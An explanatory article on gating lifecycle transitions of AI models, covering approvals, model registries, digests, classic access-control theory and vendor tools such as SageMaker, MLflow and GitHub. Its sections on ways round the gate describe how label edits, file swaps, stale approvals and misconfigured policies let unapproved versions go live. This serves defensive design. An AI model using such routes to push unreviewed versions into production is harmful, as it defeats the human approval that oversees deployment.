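# Blocking unapproved stage changes of AI systems: access control and audit logs in deployment pipelines

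## Lifecycle stages, approvals and what counts as an unauthorised transition

An AI system usually passes through several stages between its first training run and its release. Engineers build and test it, colleagues may use it for a while, and then customers or the public get it. Organisations commonly require an approval before a system moves from one stage to the next, and software can enforce this requirement. The software keeps a list of versions and their approvals, refuses moves that lack an approval, and logs each move that takes place. Banks apply such controls to models that score loan applications, hospitals apply them to models that flag patients at risk, and the companies that train the largest language models apply them to those models. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security and financial auditing, which have long dealt with who may do what and who must approve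 it.

### The basic terms

A *lifecycle stage* is a named state of an AI system, such as development or production, with its own permitted uses. The permitted uses matter more than the stage's name or where the system runs. For example, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes a "silent evaluation" stage at Duke Health, a US hospital system, in which a model runs in a live clinical setting but generates no alerts for clinical staff, so nobody's treatment depends on it.

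A *transition* occurs when one specific version of a system moves from one stage to another. An *approval* is a recorded decision to allow a particular transition. Depending on the organisation's policy, the decision can come from a person or an automatic rule. A *gate* is the mechanism that checks for an approval and then permits or refuses the transition.

The gate checks a version's stage and approval in a *model registry*, a database that lists model versions with their stage, approval status and history. A shared folder of model files does not record this information. MLflow's *Shared Model Registry*, an article from the makers of an open-source registry, stresses that a registered version never changes, so even a small edit creates a new version with a new number. A *deployment pipeline* is the chain of automated steps that takes a version from the registry, tests it and installs it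 on the servers that answer real requests (engineers call this last part *serving*). The pipeline is a program and needs its own identity to log in, called a *service account*. MLflow advises against running pipelines on an employee's personal login. The log would then show that employee as the author of every automated deployment.

Two tools from cryptography connect an approval to the thing approved. A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different result. A *digital signature* uses a pair of very long numbers called keys. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a file, tied to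 that file's digest, such as "the model with this digest passed the accuracy test". The signature shows that somebody with the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the accuracy test was any good.

Other files need digests besides the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. An *artefact* is any file that shapes the deployed system, including weights, code, configuration files and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a language model receives before each user's message.

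### Identity, permission and two kinds of control

A gate performs two checks that newcomers often confuse. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *authentication* as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. *Authorisation* comes afterwards, and one of the definitions in NIST's *authorization* entry is the process of checking that a specific entity has approval for the action it requests. An engineer who logs in with the right password and then tries to release an unreviewed model has been authenticated but should not be authorised. Both checks apply to programs as well as people, which is why the service account matters. A pipeline can prove its identity and still lack approval for a particular stage change.

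Auditors also sort controls by when they act. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* describes a preventive control as a "hard stop", such as access permissions that keep unauthorised people out of a system, and a detective control as one that identifies a breach after it has occurred. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Enterprise IS Governance, Risk Management, and Controls* classes authorisation and access control as preventive, along with separation of duties, which bars people from approving their own changes. A gate that blocks a transition is therefore preventive, while a log that someone reads later is detective and achieves little unless that person acts on what it shows.

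Official guidance tends to favour prevention. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets control standards for federal agencies, and the latest edition of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) puts new emphasis on preventive controls. If a bank's lending model scores 400 applications a day and an auditor notices an unapproved version after five days, that version has already scored 2,000 applicants. But a gate can block only the stage changes that go through it, so the organisation relies on detecting any others.

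### Version 7 of a loan-scoring model

Suppose a bank has a model that uses a loan application to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. Version 6 is in production. Dana, a developer, has trained version 7. Ravi, who had no part in building it, is the reviewer. The bank uses three stages. In development, Dana can change anything and only her team sees the results. In staging, a fixed version scores copies of applications, and no applicant's outcome depends on the score. In production, the score helps decide who gets a loan. Under the bank's policy, a version must pass tests to move to staging, and must pass tests and have Ravi's approval to move to production.

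An approved transition then goes like this.

1. Dana registers version 7. The registry stores the weights together with the code that prepares the data and the configuration file, computes a digest over the whole bundle, and records Dana as owner along with the training data and the test results. MLflow recommends that the registry reject a submission with any of the required fields missing.
2. The pipeline runs automated tests. They cover accuracy, differences between protected groups, and calibration, which means that of the applicants whom the model gives a 90 per cent chance of repaying, about 90 per cent do repay. The test program signs an attestation that the bundle with this digest passed, and version 7 moves to staging.
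3. After some weeks Dana requests the move to production. The request contains the version number, the digest, and the stages on either side of the move.
4. Ravi reads the evidence, asks Dana about whatever looks odd, and signs an approval containing the same digest.
5. The pipeline submits the request to the gate under its service account. The gate authenticates the account and confirms that the account may carry out production transitions. It then looks for the test attestation and Ravi's approval, verifies both signatures, compares both digests with the one in the registry, and confirms that the approver and the developer are different people.
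6. The registry changes the label of version 7 to "production" and retires version 6, keeping it in case the bank needs to go back. The log gains an entry with the time, the account, the digest and the approver.
7. The server that scores applications queries the registry for the current production version, downloads version 7, computes the digest again, finds that it matches, and starts to use the model.

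The service account carries out the move but cannot approve it, and Ravi approves it but installs nothing. At step 5, a missing or unreadable approval should stop the move. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls on machine learning in use, and several of the designs it describes block a model's promotion when the required evidence is missing or fails verification. A gate that does this is *fail-closed*. A gate that lets the move through when its approval database is down gives no protection when nobody can check the approvals.

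The bank might reasonably treat a less important model differently. MLflow suggests that low-risk models may go to production automatically once they meet every test threshold, while a model that involves credit decisions or health data should have a named human approver regardless of its test results.

### Five ways round the gate

An *unauthorised transition* is a stage change that takes effect without the approvals the organisation's policy requires. An engineer can cause one deliberately or by running the wrong command by mistake. A blocked attempt does not count because the stage never changed. If an authorised approver accepts a poor model after a careless review, the transition is still authorised, even though the review failed.

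Policy can also permit exceptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, says that a model should generally be validated before its first use, but allows that an urgent business need may require using it sooner. In that case, sound practice includes telling the people affected about the model's limitations and considering restrictions on its use or closer monitoring. Such early use is an *emergency override* if the bank's own rules provide for it, and otherwise an unauthorised transition.

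The crudest way to bypass the gate is to change the label. In the bank's registry, the stage of version 7 is a field in a database, and the server loads whichever version has "production" in that field. Anyone with permission to edit the field can start using version 7 on applicants without moving any files, whether or not Ravi has seen it. Anyone who obtains the service account's credentials can do the same, and the log will then show only that the pipeline made the change. This is why MLflow advises that most engineers should be able to register a model but not promote it.

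The label can also be right while the server runs something else. Suppose the registry entry for version 7 points to a file in cloud storage, and a colleague of Dana's with access to that storage replaces the file to fix a small bug. The entry still reads "version 7, approved by Ravi", but Ravi never saw the new weights. The same mismatch can occur without any change to the storage if the server's code contains an old file path. Nirujan and colleagues write more generally that an organisation has to be able to show that what it approved corresponds to what it deployed. Recomputing the digest at step 7 shows this for the file that the server loads, provided the server refuses to start on a mismatch and nobody has altered the reference digest too.

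A system's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The bank's configuration file might set the cut-off for a loan at an 80 per cent chance of repayment. If an employee lowers it to 70 on the live server, the bank begins lending to people whom the reviewed system would have refused, but the digest of the weights does not change. Rewriting a language model's system prompt can have a comparable effect. In either case, an unreviewed version of the system has gone into production, although the registry shows no transition. NIST, in a project to write security controls for AI, lists configuration settings alongside model weights as components of an AI system. One design in the review by Nirujan and colleagues computes a combined fingerprint over the data, the preparation scripts, the configuration and the weights, which reveals a change to any of them but not to files left out of the fingerprint.

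Staff may also start using a system before its review is finished. Suppose loan officers can see version 7's scores in staging and begin to consult them in difficult cases. The registry still correctly lists the model as "staging", but its scores now affect applicants' outcomes, a use the bank reserves for production. No gate in the pipeline will catch this, since no file or label has changed. The remedy is to control who can see staging output. There is some evidence that even early use inside an organisation carries risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access as a result.

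Finally, an approval can be applied to a later version than the one it was given for. Ravi approves version 7 on Monday. On Tuesday Dana finds a mistake in the training data, retrains the model and registers version 8. If the bank attaches approvals to the model's name or to a request ticket, or if the pipeline installs the latest version, version 8 goes live under Monday's approval. If the approval contains a digest of version 7, version 8 doesn't match it and the gate refuses the change. The problem is worse when an outside vendor supplies the updates. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on governing AI in heart medicine, recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the deployed version and reassess the model when the version, the input pipeline or the patient population changes. A change in the patient population can make an approval out of date while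 every digest still matches, so a gate that only checks digests won't catch it.

### Banks, hospitals and frontier developers

The stages of development, staging and production suit the bank because its model has no effect until someone acts on a score. The Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance is written for roughly this kind of system. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and it calls for challenge from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get things changed.

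Hospitals tend to care about who sees the output. At Duke Health, Gadhoumi and colleagues list four stages: model development on past records; the silent evaluation already described; an effectiveness evaluation, in which a small group of users works with the model and evaluators compare it with existing practice; and general deployment with regular monitoring. A hospital may buy a model instead of building one, so the checkpoints in Duke Health's *Empowering Safe, Fair, and Effective AI in Healthcare* start from development or procurement.

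Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, divide the lifecycle differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research, in which staff train and test models in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. The main difference from the bank is that a model that can write and run code may do damage during research, before anyone relies on its answers, so OpenAI holds that frontier training should take place without live internet access. This isolation loosens at internal deployment, when employees can give models access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy. Moving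 to internal deployment therefore changes what the model can reach as well as who can use it, and a company that required approval only for public release would not control that change.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the strength of these gates comes from very different kinds of sources. Security theorists have worked out what a gate must do, and vendors document what their products should do. Vulnerability records list known flaws in those products. Experiments test particular designs under controlled conditions, and studies of reviewers measure how often people like Ravi catch a bad change. Incident reports, AI developers' accounts of their own practice, and outside audits cover events inside real organisations. The coverage is uneven. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed architectures and prototypes among their 44 studies, but fewer tests in realistic production settings.

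## What access-control theory requires of a gate

Security researchers worked out most of what a gate has to do between the early 1970s and about 2000, for shared mainframes and payment systems. As at the bank, several people with different authority used one system, and any of them might try something they had no authority to do. Access-control theory can show, before anyone builds a pipeline, that a certain design must let an unapproved version through, but it can't show how often real pipelines follow the better designs.

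### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines for each level of secrecy cost too much. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's advice on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and write programs to reach data beyond their clearance. Locked doors don't stop these users, and they wouldn't stop Dana, who is also authorized to log in to the registry.

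The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, the idea that every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program must pass a check against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the bank's table, Dana's row has "register a version" under the registry and nothing under the production server. The service account's row has "change stage" under the registry.

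Anderson set three conditions on the mechanism that checks access. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without the last condition, nobody could know whether the other two hold. Anderson also counted any programs that run with the check suspended as part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small.

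GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of the requirements. The hardware check that confined each user's program to its own area of memory did not always run, because the program had to call GCOS III to read or write a file, and most of GCOS III ran with the check off. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several test attacks on it had already succeeded.

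Deployment pipelines can easily end up the same way. The bank's gate might be 300 lines of careful code, but the build scripts, plug-ins and administration console around it may also be able to write to production storage. By Anderson's reasoning, all of them are then part of the gate. The bank can shrink that set by relying on the digest check at the server, where the routes converge. It then has the much smaller job of protecting the reference digest instead of every route into storage.

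### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, four of which apply directly to a gate.

*Complete mediation* means that every access to every object is checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder included access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to forget. If an engineer replaces a faulty version 7 with version 6, that is a transition too, and the policy has to provide for it. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that check once and reuse the stored result. If a gate stores Ravi's approval at nine and he withdraws it at noon, the stored approval has to be updated.

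*Fail-safe defaults* means that a gate grants access only when it finds a permission, not whenever it finds no prohibition. If a bug makes the registry return nothing, a gate that refuses versions only when it finds an objection will release everything, and nobody will notice because the releases look normal. Requiring an approval instead makes the gate block every version, and people waiting for releases will soon complain. A fail-closed gate applies this principle to missing evidence.

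*Least privilege* gives each person and program only the privileges their job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs to inspect when something goes wrong. The bank's service account has to change stage labels and install files. It doesn't need to write approvals or delete log entries, and the bank can deny it both permissions in its cloud provider's permission policies.

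*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys to open a lock, as on a safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Separation of duties applies the same idea to jobs.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had failed to thrive. Gates depend on complete mediation because they can block only the changes that pass through them. If an employee swaps a file in storage or edits the cut-off on the live server, the change never reaches a check, and requiring a second approver would make no difference.

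### Clark and Wilson's model

The Air Force worried mainly about leaks. A bank has at least as much to fear from wrong records, and in 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a security model for that problem, drawing on business bookkeeping. In their model, nobody edits important data directly. People run programs that someone has inspected and certified, and the system controls who may run which program on which data. These parts carry over fairly well to an AI deployment pipeline.

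| Part of the model | What it does | In the bank's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data items | Data that only certified programs may change | Stage labels, digests, approvals |
| Transformation procedures | Certified programs that take the data from one valid state to another | "Register", "promote", "roll back" |
| Rule for outside input | A certified program must turn unchecked input into valid data or reject it | Registration accepts Dana's upload or refuses it |
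| Integrity verification procedures | Confirm that the data are in a valid state now | A nightly job compares the model on each server with the registry |
| Access triples | List which user may run which program on which data | The service account may run "promote" on loan-scoring models |
| Separation of duties | Splits a task between people, and bars whoever certifies a program from running it | Ravi approves but installs nothing; the engineer who certified the promotion script cannot run it |
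| Log | Each program appends enough detail for someone to reconstruct what it did | An entry for every registration, approval and move |

A gate checks only requests to change stage, so it misses a file that someone swaps without making a request. The nightly job can find the swap because it checks what is in each stage.

Clark and Wilson also suggested assigning people to tasks at random, so that conspirators would have to rely on luck. If one of the bank's ten reviewers is Dana's accomplice, random assignment gives her a one in ten chance of getting that reviewer, instead of the certainty she would have if she could pick her own.

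The model's weakness was its upkeep. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that a security administrator had to maintain the separation by hand, and so rarely revised it. The model also barred certifiers from running what they had certified, but it didn't record who the certifiers were, so the administrator had to remember.

### Roles and separation of duties

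Permissions listed person by person become hard to manage as staff come and go. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed attaching permissions to roles such as teller or loan officer. An administrator assigns people to roles, and those people cannot pass their permissions on to colleagues. Under the model's rules, a person can carry out an operation only if they are acting in a role, they are authorised to hold it, and it includes the operation. The rules don't make these conditions sufficient, so an organisation can add others, such as an approval.

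Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted roles to control operations because read and write permissions can't always separate one job from another. In a bank, for example, a teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need the same read and write access to the same files. Similarly, in a registry, editing a version's description and changing its stage may both write to the same database row, so anyone with write permission on that row can do both.

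Such a system can keep duties apart in two ways. Under *static separation of duties*, nobody may hold two conflicting roles, and the software can enforce this when the administrator assigns roles. Under *dynamic separation of duties*, as Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe it, one person may hold both roles but may not, for example, authorise a payment they initiated. Static separation would stop Ravi from ever building a model, which is wasteful in a team of four, and Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for most organisations. Dynamic separation lets Ravi build version 9 and Dana review it, but the software has to track who did what to each version.

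Dynamic separation of duties also has a weaker meaning. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) formally defines dynamic separation as a limit on the roles a person can have active in one session. Its example is a cashier who has to close the cash drawer before acting as supervisor. Under this definition, Dana can register version 7 as a developer, log out, log in again as a reviewer and approve it. A vendor could truthfully advertise dynamic separation of duties in a product that allows this.

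Simon and Zurko use more precise terms. In *object-based* separation, nobody may act on an item they have acted on before. That would stop Dana from approving version 7, but also from correcting a typo in its description. In *history-based* separation, nobody may perform all the steps of a task on the same item. The bank's rule that no author approves their own version is history-based, and a list of roles alone cannot enforce it.

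### The gate as a rule

These requirements combine into a single rule. The gate allows requester r to move the bundle with digest d from stage s to stage s′ if and only if:

1. d is now in stage s, and the pair (s, s′) is in P;
2. r holds the right to request the move from s to s′;
3. |A(d, s, s′) − authors(d)| ≥ k;
4. the approvals and the policy are current.

P is the list of permitted pairs. The bank's list contains (development, staging) and (staging, production) but not (development, production). A(d, s, s′) is the set of distinct approvers in the required role who have signed an approval for exactly this digest and this move. Subtracting authors(d) removes anyone who helped to make the bundle. The bars mean "the number of", and k is the number of approvers the policy requires. If the policy requires several kinds of approval, each kind is counted separately. For version 7 to enter production,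 the gate needs one attestation from the test program and one approval from a reviewer, so k is 1 for each. An approval is "current" if nobody has revoked it, it has not expired or been used for an earlier move, and the gate is reading the policy now in force. An emergency override can have its own entry in the policy, with a different role and a short expiry.

If the gate lacked only the list of permitted pairs of stages, Dana could request that version 7 move straight from development to production. Ravi might well sign the request if a deadline were close, and one reviewer's approval would then let the version skip the weeks in staging that the bank's policy requires.

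Without the condition on the requester, anyone at the bank can trigger the release once the approvals are in. This is the mildest failure, since the model that goes live is still the one Ravi approved, but a trainee could release it on a Friday night when nobody is on call.

The approval count has several parts, and each can fail separately. If k drops to zero, version 7 needs no reviewer. If the approver needn't hold the reviewer role, a friend of Dana's in marketing can approve. If the approvers needn't be distinct, Ravi can sign twice to satisfy a policy of two approvals. If an approval omits the digest, version 7's approval also admits version 8. If it omits the move, and the bank also asked Ravi to sign for entry to staging, that signature would admit the version to production too. And if the gate doesn't exclude a version's authors, Dana can approve her own work whenever she is on the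 list of reviewers, as she probably will be in a small team.

Finally, a gate must check that approvals and policies are current. Suppose Ravi approves version 7 in March, the bank pulls it back to staging in May after complaints, and somebody requests production again in June. The March approval still matches the digest and the requested move, so a gate that ignores whether approvals are current will put version 7 back into production with the fault that caused the complaints. Similarly, if the bank raises the number of required signatures, k, from 1 to 2 in April but the gate keeps using its old copy of the policy, a single signature is still enough.

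The hardest term to fill in is probably authors(d). A bundle contains training data, preparation scripts and configuration as well as weights, and different people may have worked on each. One person may also have several accounts, so Simon and Zurko recommend grouping them so that the software separates duties between people rather than between logins. If Dana has an AI coding agent write the training script and the agent submits it under its own service account, the registry may list that account as the author instead of Dana, and she could then approve the bundle.

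### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

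The user did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write.

A deployment pipeline can be a confused deputy too. Suppose an engineer without release rights starts a job with "production" as its target. The gate receives the request from the service account, which has release rights, so condition 2 passes. To prevent this, r has to include the person who started the job, and the gate has to check that person's rights as well as the account's. A closer parallel to Hardy's case involves no transition request. If the pipeline lets engineers choose where to save a test report, and its account can write anywhere in the bank's storage,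 an engineer can enter the path of the live configuration file and overwrite it, erasing the loan cut-off.

Tymshare first gave the compiler a command for choosing which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each identify one object and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and the compiler could not mix them up. In a pipeline, the gate could issue a short-lived credential valid for one digest and one move, and the service account would have no standing authority over production. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proved that access-control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different. Semgrep's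 *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, recommends capabilities for AI agents that browse and act on the web. These agents hold their own authority while following other people's instructions.

### Time of check and time of use

A gate can also check one file and release another. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied flaws in which a program checks a property of an object and then acts as if it still holds when it no longer does. Researchers had described such flaws in the 1970s under the heading *time of check to time of use*.

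In Bishop and Dilger's main example, a Unix program with full privileges is about to write to the file /tmp/X on a user's behalf. It confirms that the user may write to /tmp/X, then opens the file by name. Between these two steps, the user deletes the file and creates a link with the same name to the system's password file, so the program opens the password file instead. The attack works only if there is a gap between the check and the action and the attacker can change what the name refers to during that gap.

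At the bank, the gate might verify the approvals for "loan-scorer, latest" at 10:00, and the server might download "loan-scorer, latest" at 10:05. If Dana registers version 8 at 10:03, even without malice, the server gets version 8, which the gate did not check. On Unix, a program can avoid this problem by using a file descriptor, a direct reference to an open file that other programs cannot redirect as they can a name. A digest is stricter because it also reveals changes to the contents of an open file.

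A server that computes the digest of a file on disk and then reopens the file to load it reintroduces the gap between checking the file and loading it. The server should read the file into memory once, compute the digest of that copy, and load the same copy.

Approvals can also change in the meantime, for instance if Ravi revokes his at 10:03. The registry can check the approvals and change the label in one indivisible database operation, and the server can check again before it starts the model. Someone must still decide whether to stop models that are already running. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the same dilemma for a user who loses access to a file while working on it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting the user off may disrupt legitimate work.

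### What the theory takes for granted

Anderson stated that the reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified every user, on secure premises and communication lines, and on working hardware. A programmer could also leave a hidden way into the system, so Anderson's panel wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a secure environment.

The most doubtful assumption for a gate is probably that its administrator is honest. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up the chain. Similarly, Dana may be unable to approve version 7 but able to edit the list of reviewers or the gate's own code. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) note that some role-based models allow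 for administrators who are not fully trusted. The bank can do something similar by requiring a second person to approve changes to roles, policy and gate code, although somebody still has to set up the initial list of reviewers.

The rule also treats a valid signature as proof that its owner signed. An attacker who steals Ravi's key can satisfy condition 3 without Ravi knowing, even if the gate works as designed. A higher k helps only if the approvers keep their keys in separate places.

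The rule also cannot detect a bad policy. If someone adds (development, production) to P by mistake, the gate will still enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

Separation of duties treats a signature given after ten seconds the same as one given after a week's work, and it cannot detect collusion. Simon and Zurko claim only that it forces a fraudster to find an accomplice, which raises the risk of getting caught.

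## How model registries and deployment pipelines enforce approvals

Commercial and open-source products implement parts of this rule at three points. A registry can restrict who edits a version's stage, a deployment pipeline can wait for a reviewer before it installs anything, and the servers can block unapproved software from starting. Most public information about these controls comes from vendors' documentation, which is good evidence of how the products are designed. It often describes exceptions, because customers need to know about them. But it doesn't show how many customers turn a control on or set it up correctly, and it may omit bugs.

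### Stage permissions in Amazon SageMaker

SageMaker is the machine learning service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Its registry stores a stage and a status with each model version. The predefined stages are Proposal, Development, QA (quality assurance), PreProduction, Production and Archived, and the statuses include PendingApproval, Approved and Rejected. Customers can also define their own. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes "approval gates at critical transition points", for example to keep a data scientist from moving a model from Development to Production.

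AWS enforces these gates through its general permission system. An administrator gives each role a policy, which lists the actions the role may take, the items it may take them on, and any conditions. AWS refuses a request that no policy allows. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* has sample policies for three roles:

- A data scientist may register or update a version as "Development, Approved", and may set a version to "QA, PendingApproval".
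- A quality assurance specialist may set a version to "QA, Approved" or "QA, Rejected", and may then set it to "Production, PendingApproval".
- A lead engineer may set a version to "Production, Approved" or "Production, Rejected", and may also set it to "Development, PendingApproval".

Suppose Dana has the data scientist's policy and Ravi has the lead engineer's. Dana cannot put version 7 into production because her policy doesn't cover that stage. Ravi can, but he is supposed to wait for the specialist.

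However, these policies check only the requested stage and status. The sample code in AWS's *Update a model package stage and status example (boto3)* sends the new stage and status but not the version's current stage. If Ravi requests "Production, Approved" for version 7 while it is still in Development, the request matches his policy and AWS permits it, even though the specialist has never seen the model. The specialist could also put forward a version for production without first approving it in QA. In terms of the gate rule, the policies check s′ but not s, so by themselves they cannot enforce the list of permitted pairs, P.

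AWS does supply the missing check, but the sample policies don't use it. AWS lists separate condition keys (the properties a policy can test) for a version's current stage and current status, and both work with the update action. The bank could add them like this:

| Role | Requested stage and status | Current stage and status to require |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | QA, PendingApproval | Development, Approved |
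| QA specialist | QA, Approved or Rejected | QA, PendingApproval |
| QA specialist | Production, PendingApproval | QA, Approved |
| Lead engineer | Production, Approved or Rejected | Production, PendingApproval |

These conditions allow version 7 to reach production only through QA. They would also stop Ravi from rejecting a version he has already approved for production, so the bank needs another entry for withdrawing a faulty model.

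The samples need other edits before use. Their text calls the middle stage "QA" but the code calls it "Staging", and the condition requires an exact match. If a bank names its stage "QA" and copies the code unchanged, AWS will refuse the specialist's approvals, so this error at least fails safely. A less noticeable problem is that the sample policies cover every model in the account, so a lead engineer hired for the marketing models could approve the loan model.

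The policies also separate roles rather than people. SageMaker's own condition keys for the update action don't record who built a version, but the bank could put the author's name in a tag and have the policy check it, provided Dana cannot edit the tag.

### The separate approval status

Alongside the stages, SageMaker has a field called the approval status. It starts at PendingManualApproval and can change to Approved or Rejected. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing this field to Approved starts the deployment for customers who use Amazon's ready-made project templates. A person can make the change, or a program can make it when the model's test score is high enough.

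"Approved" can therefore refer to a version's status within the Development stage, which permits very little, or to its separate approval status, which can release it to customers. The sample policy for data scientists has no condition on the approval status, so it appears to let Dana set version 7 to "Development, Approved" and its approval status to "Approved" in a single update. If the bank uses the templates, version 7 would then deploy while still in the Development stage. Adding a condition on the approval status, which AWS also supports, would prevent this.

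A policy can also control which versions are used. In AWS, an administrator can make the permission to load a registered version into training or hosting services depend on the version's current stage. The bank's servers could then load only versions at "Production, Approved". But the permission to update an *endpoint*, the address to which applications send their requests, has no condition on the model's stage. An engineer with that permission could switch the loan endpoint to a different configuration without changing anything in the registry.

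### Aliases, tags and separate copies

MLflow once relied on stages too. Sample output in MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* still includes a field for the current stage, but the guide now organises deployment around aliases and tags. An *alias* is a movable name, such as "champion", that points to one version. A *tag* is text attached to a version, such as "validation_status: approved". The bank's production code would request the champion loan model. When someone moves the alias to version 7, the code loads version 7 at its next request.

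This is convenient, but neither feature enforces approval. Loading by alias returns whichever version the alias points to, regardless of its tags. Version 7 could become champion while its validation status is still "pending", unless the bank writes its own program to check the tag first.

For access control, MLflow suggests a separate registered model for each environment, with its own permissions. A version is then promoted by copying it from the staging model to the production model, which Dana cannot edit. The sample code selects the version by alias, so if Dana moves the alias after Ravi's review, the code copies a different version from the one Ravi reviewed. Copying by version number avoids this gap between check and use.

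For mature production systems, MLflow recommends promoting the code and training a new model in each environment. Retraining generally produces different weights, so an approval tied to the digest of the staging weights wouldn't match the production model. Ravi would need to approve the training code and data instead, and the bank would need to test the production model before it scored any applicants.

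Databricks, the company that created MLflow, hosts the MLflow registry inside Unity Catalog, its system for governing data and models. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* recommends this setup, and the company now labels its older registry "legacy". Unity Catalog requires every model to have a "signature", which in MLflow is a description of the model's inputs and outputs and does not show who approved it.

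The data company Snowflake describes different setups depending on who may decide which model version goes live. If the model's owner may decide, production code can call the model's default version or an alias. If someone else decides, Snowflake recommends a tag that only a production role can change, or a separate production area to which that role copies approved versions.

Under the default-version scheme, the first version that Dana logs immediately becomes the production version, because a Snowflake model must always have a default version. Snowflake suggests first logging a dummy version that only returns an error, so that the scheme fails closed until a real version is ready.

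The separate production area is probably the strongest of these options, because the live copy has its own permissions. But in Snowflake's example, the role that promotes models also inherits the developers' role, so anyone holding it could build and promote a model alone.

### Waiting for a reviewer in GitHub

Pipeline tools can make a release wait for a second person, which a registry's permissions can't easily do. GitHub hosts source code, and its Actions service runs automated jobs on that code, including deployments. An *environment* is a named destination, such as "production", with its own rules. A job that refers to an environment must satisfy those rules before it starts.

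One such rule requires a reviewer. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can list up to six people or teams, but the job proceeds as soon as one of them approves, so k in the gate rule is fixed at 1. If the bank lists its model risk team and its security team, either team can approve the job alone. To require both approvals, the bank can connect an outside approval system through a custom rule, a feature that GitHub still describes as a preview.

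Until October 2023, a listed reviewer on GitHub could start a deployment and then approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced a setting that prevents this, but administrators have to turn it on. The setting blocks only the person who started the deployment, who may not be the model's author. If Dana trains version 7 of a model and a teammate starts the deployment, Dana can still approve it if she is a listed reviewer. An organization that wants to prevent this would need a separate check on authorship.

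Other rules limit when and from where a job can deploy. A timer can hold a job for up to 30 days. The bank could use this to guarantee its weeks in staging, although the timer doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the results. An administrator can restrict deployment to certain *branches*, which are separate lines of work on the code. However, the option "Protected branches only" lets all branches deploy if no branch in the project is protected.

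Many of these rules also depend on the customer's subscription. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and timers work only for public projects. A company with private code can define a production environment on Pro or Team but cannot require a reviewer to approve deployments to it. On Free, it cannot define an environment for private code.

### Promotion by a service account only

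Some organisations let only the pipeline's service account promote a model. If Ravi and four colleagues can also edit the production label, they can do it from a laptop, an administration page or an old script, and the bank has to protect five logins. Restricting edits to the service account means every ordinary release runs through the same code, which can also make checks that registry permissions can't, such as whether the approver and the author are different people.

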